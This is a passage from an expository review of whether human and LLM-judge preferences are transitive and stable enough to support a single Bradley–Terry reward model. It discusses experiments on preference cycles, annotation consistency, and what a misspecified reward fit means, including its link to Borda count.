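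Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, challenged this conclusion after reconsidering Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals. One problem was that the chi-square distribution Tversky used does not apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie at the edge of what the hypothesis allows. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation, but their paper was rarely cited. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of it over 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's. However, a Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion.

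No Bradley–Terry reward describes the first participant's choices, though, whether or not the cycle in the ranking was real. Their cycle sum around the five gambles is 7.7, almost six times its standard error if the votes were independent. All five gambles won about half of their comparisons, so the best-fitting scale gives them nearly equal rewards. It predicts probabilities between 0.44 and 0.56 for every pair, but in some pairs this person chose one gamble 85% of the time.

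Regenwetter and colleagues' other objection concerns what counts as a transitive preference. They describe an academic who always meets her student at the nearest of three places, A, B and C. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the places from nearest to farthest are ABC from the first building, BCA from the second and CAB from the third. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

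They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random each time. For up to five options, this is possible exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This condition is neither weaker nor stronger than having a ranking in the sense used here:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking | Bradley–Terry scale | Mixture of rankings |
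|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | Nearly (predicts 0.692) | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | No (predicts 0.845) | Yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No (predicts 0.8) | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes | No (predicts 0.988) | No |

By this test, there is little evidence that people have intransitive preferences. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice shares outside the mixture model, but only one violated it significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting datasets, two violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations of data that broke the model, their test detected the violation 77%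 of the time on average. The number of cyclic triples predicted significant violations poorly. The two significant cases had 29 and 46, while datasets consistent with the model had from 0 to 55.

This defence of transitivity does not give reward models a fixed function to learn, because in the mixture model a person can have a different ranking on every occasion. The academic's preferences are consistent within each building, but a reward model that takes only the options as input would be fitting a Condorcet cycle. A reward model needs choices that satisfy at least weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues object to as a test of whether people's preferences are transitive.

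The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that choice shares can't settle even the narrower question. In his example, a person judges all three pairs once in each of 100 rounds. If the person follows the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA in about a third of the rounds each, the shares are 0.66, 0.67 and 0.33. If the person instead chooses in a cycle every time, in one direction in 66 rounds and in the other in 34, the shares are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, which also satisfy the triangle inequality.

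Birnbaum therefore recommends asking every question twice in each round and keeping the whole pattern of choices from that round. In his model, a person's true preferences stay fixed during a round, and each answer has probability e of being an error. The two answers to the same question then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%. Researchers can use the error rates to estimate how often the true preferences formed a cycle. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) disputes the tests that Birnbaum later used to argue that people's repeated choices are not independent. But Birnbaum agrees that the existing evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming".

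Stronger evidence came later, from lotteries built like the previous section's three responses, which have equal averages but beat each other in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed the lotteries so that someone who favours whichever one is likelier to pay more will choose in a cycle. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences and noise. Individuals can apparently have cyclic preferences when an experimenter designs the options to produce them. These results don't show how often cycles occur with ordinary options, and two answers from a language model have little in common with a pair of gambles.

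### Language models as judges

Language models now often take the place of human judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three of them on answers to questions that call for a detailed explanation. GPT-4o's preferences formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash's in 15.3%. Each model judged every pair three times at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, and the majority verdict was used. Agreement between such runs is weak evidence of a firm preference, since a nearly even choice can come out the same way every time.

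The violation rate also depends on which triples are counted. Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if the same answer wins its first two comparisons. Such a triple can't contain a cycle, so leaving it out raises the rate. A judge who tossed coins would produce cycles in 25% of all triples, but in 50% of the triples whose first two comparisons form a chain.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty by using the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared on 4.0% of instructions when the answers came from three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when the models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every case. Because these cycles appear in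 the probabilities, chance in a single vote cannot explain them.

Position bias explains only some of the cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the two answers reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Swapping affected GPT-4-Turbo much less, and its cycles were more common on instructions where swapping changed a preference. But it also produced cycles on instructions where swapping changed nothing. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

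When Xu and colleagues averaged win rates over instructions to rank 20 models, the cycles disappeared, but the win rates still departed from Bradley–Terry. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts the same rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 0.72. This mismatch matters less for a leaderboard than for a reward model, which has to score individual responses to individual prompts.

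Language models look more consistent on gambles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Tversky's gambles and two newer sets. Across 600 tests, it checked the choices against weak stochastic transitivity and against the mixture of rankings. Substantial evidence of a violation was rare and appeared only in versions Meta had trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

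The most thorough test of a single scale appears in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026). Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt. Chawla et al. measured how far each triple's preferences fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the average shortfall with that of votes simulated from a single scale. The shortfall was larger than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, including when they held the wording and order fixed. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and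 the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The simulations use each item's average win rate in place of its hidden score, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. The claim to have ruled out every possible single scale is therefore a little too strong, though the cycles don't depend on this approximation.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales, in which each choice uses one scale drawn at random. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single scale. It did clearly better on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, but little or no better on jokes and city populations. This supports the idea that some models switch between several consistent orderings, but it doesn't explain every violation. Gemma 4 31B failed the single-scale test on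 the moral dilemmas, yet the fitted mixture gave all its weight to one ordering. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings.

The city task shows that failing any of these tests doesn't rule out a true scalar. Every city has a population, so a true scalar certainly exists, but the models' choices still didn't fit a single scale. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its orderings and 41st in the most common one.

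### The missing tests on people

Few tests use repeated human votes on language-model responses, and the large public datasets help little. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences, but Jahan and colleagues test only the model judges for cycles. Most of the human labels come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, which counts one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. These labels cannot form a cycle, because if A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is later and higher-scoring than C.

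The human data on the moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues analyse come from many people. The best fit has three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ordering with the largest weight favours children and pregnant women, and the next favours people of high status. This is evidence against a single scale for the whole population, though on a question chosen for being divisive. It does not show whether each person has a scale.

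In most tests with gambles, an individual's choices fit a ranking, though not in all the tests designed to produce violations. The evidence for a Bradley–Terry scale is weaker, because choices like those of Tversky's first participant contradict it even if the ranking holds. Neither the ranking nor the scale has been tested much on people's judgments of ordinary language-model responses, and results from model judges can't fill the gap because the rates differ so much between models. A developer could test whether one scale fits a particular pool of annotators with 200 prompts, three responses to each and 20 votes on every pair, or 12,000 votes in all.

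## Checking whether the judgments are stable

The tests for cycles treat P(A over B) as a fixed number for each pair of responses. But that number might depend on the annotator's mood, the wording of the question or the other responses on the screen. A reward r(prompt, response) has no input for any of these, so if they change the preference probability, the reward can at best describe an average over the conditions in which the annotators worked.

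This problem arises if a judge prefers A to B 85% of the time under one wording of the question and 55% under another. Random changes in a judge's answers are not enough to cause it, since a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly also gives different answers on different days.

### Four checks

Each check asks the same annotator for a second judgment after changing something that the reward model cannot see.

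| Check | What a failure would show |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same comparison later | The judgment is noisy, the annotator has no settled view, or the view has changed |
| Reword the question or the instructions | The judgment depends on the wording as well as on the responses |
| Swap the order of the responses | Position on the screen affects the judgment |
| Change the alternatives | The value of a response depends on what appears beside it |

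The plain repeat is the baseline for the other checks. If a judge gives the same answer 80% of the time on a plain repeat and also 80% after a rewording, there is no sign that the wording mattered.

We can't tell why answers changed by asking each question twice. Suppose half of all judgments are firm and the other half are coin tosses. The two answers then agree 75% of the time, the same rate as if every judgment favored one option with probability 0.854. Asking a third time doesn't help, because all three answers agree 62.5% of the time in both cases. Four answers agree 56.3% of the time in the first case and 53.1% in the second, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

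An option's position can affect people's choices even when all the options are identical. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist.

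The standard way to change the alternatives is to add a decoy. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a 1982 design in which some participants choose between two products, such as a cheap one and a good one. Others also see a third product that is worse than the good one in every respect, but not worse than the cheap one in every respect. If the third product makes more people choose the good one over the cheap one, their choice depends on an option that should be irrelevant. *DeepHalo* (2026) models such effects by giving each option a fixed value plus adjustments for the other options present, whereas a reward model has only the fixed value. Checking for decoy effects matters most when annotators rank several responses at once.

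A judgment can pass all four checks and still measure the wrong thing. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, even if the developer meant something else.

### Preferences that depend on the method

The best-known instability of this kind appears when people choose between bets and then price them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. In each pair of bets, one had a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. Students who chose the bet they were more likely to win often put a higher price on the other one. The experiments varied whether the students named a buying or a selling price, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

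In an interview after one such experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student about these two bets:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11/36 | 35/36 |
| Prize | 1,600 points | 400 points |
| Loss otherwise | 150 points | 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| The student's three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose B over A all three times, but also bid more for A all three times. Random error is unlikely to explain such a regular reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, whereas choosing has no natural starting point. The bids for B fit this idea, since they equal the full prize with no adjustment.

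Repeating the same question would not have revealed any problem with this student's judgments. A reward fitted to the choices would rank B above A and one fitted to the prices would rank A above B, yet each would match its own data perfectly.

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) concluded from such reversals that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ordering of the options. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different orderings.

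However, a judgment that someone works out on the spot can still be stable. Most people don't remember the product of 17 and 24, but they get 408 whenever they calculate it correctly. Working out judgments this way is a problem for a true reward only if the judgment depends on something other than the prompt and the response.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of judging chatbot responses. People scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs, with ties allowed. The two methods agreed in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other did not, but in 14.2% of all comparisons the methods favoured opposite responses.

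Much of this mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between annotators. When four people made pairwise choices, the fourth agreed with the other three 62.7% of the time. Cases where only one side called a tie counted as half an agreement. Ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time under the same scoring, so changing the method produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

Bansal and colleagues found better evidence of a systematic effect. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another on its ratings, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. The method of evaluation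 therefore affected which reward model looked better, though the gap under ratings is too small to mean much.

### Answers without opinions

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers (recounted in *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Many seemed to have no stable attitude and to answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

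Non-attitudes by themselves are compatible with a Bradley–Terry reward. If a judge tosses a fair coin between A and B, the preference probability is one half and the two rewards are equal. The problem arises when developers pool annotators. Suppose those with an opinion prefer A 90% of the time. If everyone has an opinion, the reward gap is 2.20. If only 40% do and the rest toss coins, the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.66 and the reward gap is also 0.66. The gap therefore depends on how many people had an opinion as well as how strongly they held it.

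Annotators may also not be firmly committed to their choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and then explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. In 91% of these 200 cases, the person did not object. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

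This experiment shows that a plausible written reason is poor evidence of a settled preference. It is not a retest, since nobody made the same comparison twice. The original choice was also no longer on the screen, and some people may have noticed the swap without mentioning it.

### Ratings of similar items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues use two datasets to argue that many annotations used in RLHF are not genuine preferences. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

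In preference datasets, people rarely judge the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for similar items that the same person had rated, using a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
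| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

These percentages are not rates of instability. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. The other 71 had different responses, which can receive different scores even if the reward is stable.

The PRISM percentage also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. A robustness check at the same 0.9 threshold uses a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. More than half of the pairs in this pool have the same prompt, and PRISM annotators often scored several models' responses to one prompt. Large differences between those scores may simply mean that some responses were better.

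Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
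| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The 44 cases show that some people score identical text very differently. They cannot show how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also don't establish the causes. The researchers assigned the types by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score for a greeting to another. But the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have been comparing it with the other responses on the screen.

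In PluriHarms, the 673 candidate pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, because many people rated each one. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differed in substance. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. A careful annotator could score these two prompts differently, so the 35.7% includes some reasonable distinctions.

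The other three pairs provide a better test because Ghafouri and colleagues considered their prompts equivalent. Of the ratings, 70.8% differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers might have good reason to find the first reactor prompt more alarming. PluriHarms also has no exact repeats, so we can't tell how much these ratings would have varied if the wording had stayed the same.

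Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. For each annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Annotators below the median on this ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than those above it.

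But ratings can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt about weapons and 0 to every prompt about cooking has a ratio near zero. Someone who grades the weapons prompts by how dangerous they are has a higher ratio, but may be judging more carefully. The 13-point difference might therefore reflect two styles of rating.

To see whether this affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms and took the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that leaving out the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to combine two counts from their detailed results, 17 flips when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 17 alone would be about 11% of prompts. Some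 verdicts would probably flip with any random half of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering out less consistent annotators improves a reward model.

### A retest after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

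| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 32% may not have been reversals, because the scale had a middle option, "about the same", and moving to it from a slight preference counted as a change. If every change had been a reversal, the formula from Birnbaum's error model would imply an error rate of 20%. For comparison, someone who answered at random but used the middle option as often as the participants did would prefer the same response again about 41% of the time.

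If people have a true reward and perceive it with noise, they should repeat strong preferences more consistently than slight ones, because a larger reward gap makes a choice more reliable. In the study, strong preferences were more repeatable by 15 percentage points, but the standard error is about 11 points, so the difference could be chance. The study then tested its models only on strong preferences, which have cleaner labels, but this test shows little about how well a model predicts close choices.

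Judgments of other qualities can be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference. Also, on the five-point scale of the October retest, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

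Adding repeats to an annotation project is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank annotators precisely. With 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

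### Whether averaging removes the problem

Defenders of the standard assumption can accept these results and treat the instability as noise. Individual answers vary, but averages over many of them may still recover a stable value. More detailed models can allow for annotators who make more errors or pairs that are harder to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

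The reply works if the errors are random. A rating can be written as

rating = value + effect of the conditions + random error

Averaging n independent ratings shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√n. But if all the ratings come from the same conditions, averaging does not reduce the effect of those conditions.

PluriHarms contains an example of each case. In one of the equivalent pairs, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, one for a security researcher and the other for a penetration testing student. The two scores differed by more than 30 points for 22% of annotators, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, a similar share of annotators (24%) gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over about 90 people removed the instability in the first case but left a 15-point gap in the second.

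Averages can therefore be highly reproducible and still biased. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the average preferences in each. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, so another sample of similar annotators working under the same conditions would probably give similar averages. But two random halves of the participants in the stockings experiment would also have agreed, because both would have favoured the pair on the right.

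Even random errors can distort the reward scale. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C both fall from 0.731 to 0.685, and the probability of choosing A over C falls from 0.881 to 0.805. The ranking stays the same, but the cycle sum is now 0.137 instead of zero. A model that includes the error rate can correct this, which supports the defenders' reply.

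The effect of labeling errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained a small reward model on the result. The model changed its preference on 20% of new pairs when the reversed labels were chosen at random, and on 40% when they belonged to the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. The second test exaggerates the errors annotators would make, since even random guessing gets half of the close pairs right. But people probably do make more errors on close pairs, so a model that assumes the same error rate for every pair will be wrong.

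A richer model can correct for a systematic effect only if it can estimate that effect from the data. Suppose the reward gap between A and B is 0.5 and appearing first adds 0.4 to a response's log-odds of being chosen. If A always appears first, the estimated gap is 0.9, and more data of this kind cannot separate the reward from the effect of position. If each response appears first half the time, the average choice probability implies a gap of 0.48, and a model that includes position can recover 0.5 exactly.

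Wording is harder to deal with than order. Two responses have only two orders, and giving them equal weight is an obvious choice, but a question can be worded in any number of ways, which may draw attention to different qualities. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% in a version that asked the questions in a different order. Using both versions would reveal the difference but not which figure is right.

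Still, a systematic effect doesn't prove that no true reward exists. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes in a simple driving game with a known reward: minus 1 for each move, plus 1 for a coin and plus 50 for reaching the goal. People might prefer the route that has collected more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people, or in some settings just changing the question, moved their preferences toward one of these standards. The game's reward stayed the same throughout, so the shift came from how people used it to answer.

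### Context that belongs in the input

Sometimes the remedy is to give the reward model more information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* replaces r(prompt, response) with a function that also takes the user's stored information, because the same answer may suit one user and not another. Its model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly. Existing reward models averaged 58.8% with the same stored information, so the new model also had to learn from people's judgments how to use it.

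Context belongs in the input if it changes which response is better and will be available when the system answers. The date meets both conditions for a question about who is president of South Africa, as does an earlier message in which the user says they are a doctor. The position of a response on the annotator's screen meets neither, so developers should randomise it or estimate and remove its effect.

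If one group of annotators chooses the more helpful response and another chooses the safer one, they are answering different questions, and it makes sense to fit a separate reward for each. The choice is less clear when two wordings meant to ask the same thing get different answers, because the developer then has to decide which answers count.

Lambert and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, while human preferences drift. Suppose an annotator judges a medical answer differently a week later. If they have since learned that the recommended dose was wrong, the second judgment is better. If they were tired the second time, the first may be better. A retest would show the same change in both cases, so choosing between the judgments requires a view about which conditions are better for judging. An idealised reward is based on such a view.

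Adding context also weakens the claim that a true reward exists. If every judgment had its own context, some reward would fit any set of choices, and we would learn nothing about people from the claim. The claim is informative only if each context covers enough comparisons to test for cycles and a single scale. Once the input includes the building, the choices of the academic who meets her student at the nearest of three places would form a ranking without cycles.

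## Working out what a fitted reward means when no true reward exists

Training returns a reward function whether or not a true one exists. If none of the functions a reward model can represent matches the process that produced the data, statisticians call the model misspecified. Even then, the fitted reward has an exact meaning. It is the function, among those the model can represent, whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, on average over the pairs that people compared.

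### The closest fit

Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability P, and a reward predicts probability Q. The average loss on this pair is

−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q) = H(P) + KL(P, Q)

H(P), the entropy, is the loss of a model that predicts P exactly. It depends only on how divided the judges are, so training can't reduce it. KL(P, Q), the excess loss, is again the KL divergence, here between two probabilities for a single choice. It is zero only when Q equals P, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Training searches for the reward with the smallest average excess loss. The econometrician Halbert White showed in 1982 that, under fairly general conditions, maximum likelihood converges to the model that minimizes this average, even when every model in the class is wrong.

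If the reward class contains a true reward, the excess loss can reach zero on every pair at once. It then doesn't matter how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. Without a true reward, improving the prediction for one pair makes the prediction for another worse, and the pairs that appear most often have the most influence on the fitted reward.

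### How consistent people form an inconsistent pool

Everyone in a population can have a consistent ranking while the pool has none. The standard example, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, has three groups of equal size:

| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Two thirds of people choose | A | B | C |

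The pooled preferences form a Condorcet cycle, with a probability of 2/3 at each step. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same value, because the cycle is symmetric in the responses and the loss has only one minimum (apart from an added constant). This reward predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 nats per comparison, about 0.057 more than the 0.637 of a model that correctly predicts 2/3.

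The fitted rewards would also be equal if people chose between responses by tossing a coin. Someone who sees only the fitted numbers can't tell that population from this one, in which two thirds of people prefer one response to the other in every pair.

The equal rewards also depend on comparing every pair equally often. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other two pairs makes up 10%, the fitted reward for A is 0.56 higher than for B, with C halfway between them. If 80% are between B and C instead, B comes first and C last. The same opinions can produce either ranking, depending on how often the developer shows people each pair.

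### Ranking by Borda count

Most disagreements are less symmetrical than this one, and the fitted reward usually ranks the responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator applies or a momentary error. They proved that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a judge prefers it to the other responses.

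The proof uses the fact that, at the lowest loss, a tiny change in any one reward makes no difference. If every pair appears equally often, this gives an equation for each response a:

sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all rivals b = sum of P(a over b) over all rivals b

The left side is the average number of rivals the fit predicts response a will beat, and the right side is the average number it beats in the data. The two totals match even when the fit is wrong about individual pairs. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total.

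*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose among three colours, A, B and C. Three of them rank the colours A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Share of judges | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Suppose five judges compare A, B and C in pairs. A beats B and C by three votes to two each, and B beats C by five to none. B wins 7 votes in total, A wins 6 and C wins 2, so the fitted reward puts B first, 0.31 above A, and wrongly predicts that most judges prefer B to A. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and a scalar reward could match them all by ranking A first, B second and C third, but training with the Bradley–Terry loss does not produce that ranking.

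If the judges compared only A and B, without C, the fit would put A first instead of B. All five judges rank C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse copy of B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner under Borda count. Language models often write several near-copies of the same answer, so the winner can change without anyone intending it.

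Judges can also exploit the rule. If the three who favour A falsely report the ranking A, C, B, B's total falls from 7 votes to 4, and A comes first with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. A paid annotator has little reason to do so, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have one.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any function. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can't always follow the Borda count. Such a reward can even rank a response above one that everybody prefers to it. Responses that appear more often in the data get more weight in the Borda count's average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves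 this weighted version for DPO, where the ranking follows each response's win rate against responses drawn with the same frequencies as in the dataset.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effects of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The standard they used can usually be inferred from the prompt, so the researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

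| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both standards applies neither fully. It gives harmful responses the higher score far more often than the harmlessness model does, although half its labels came from the harmlessness standard. A separate experiment with artificial data tested the Borda ranking itself, which this one did not, and the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda counts.

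### When the fit disagrees with average utility

Developers who pool many people's judgments may hope the fitted reward reflects the average benefit to those people. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 units. On average, users gain 1.2 units. But if everyone's choices follow Bradley–Terry, users prefer the answer that mentions the grants only 41.5% of the time. The fitted reward for that answer is therefore 0.34 lower than for the other, so training would discourage mentioning the grants.

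Calling this an error assumes that utilities are comparable across people. If 10 units for a low-income student were worth only as much as 1 unit for a high-income student, mentioning the grants would lower average utility by 0.6, and the fitted order would be correct.

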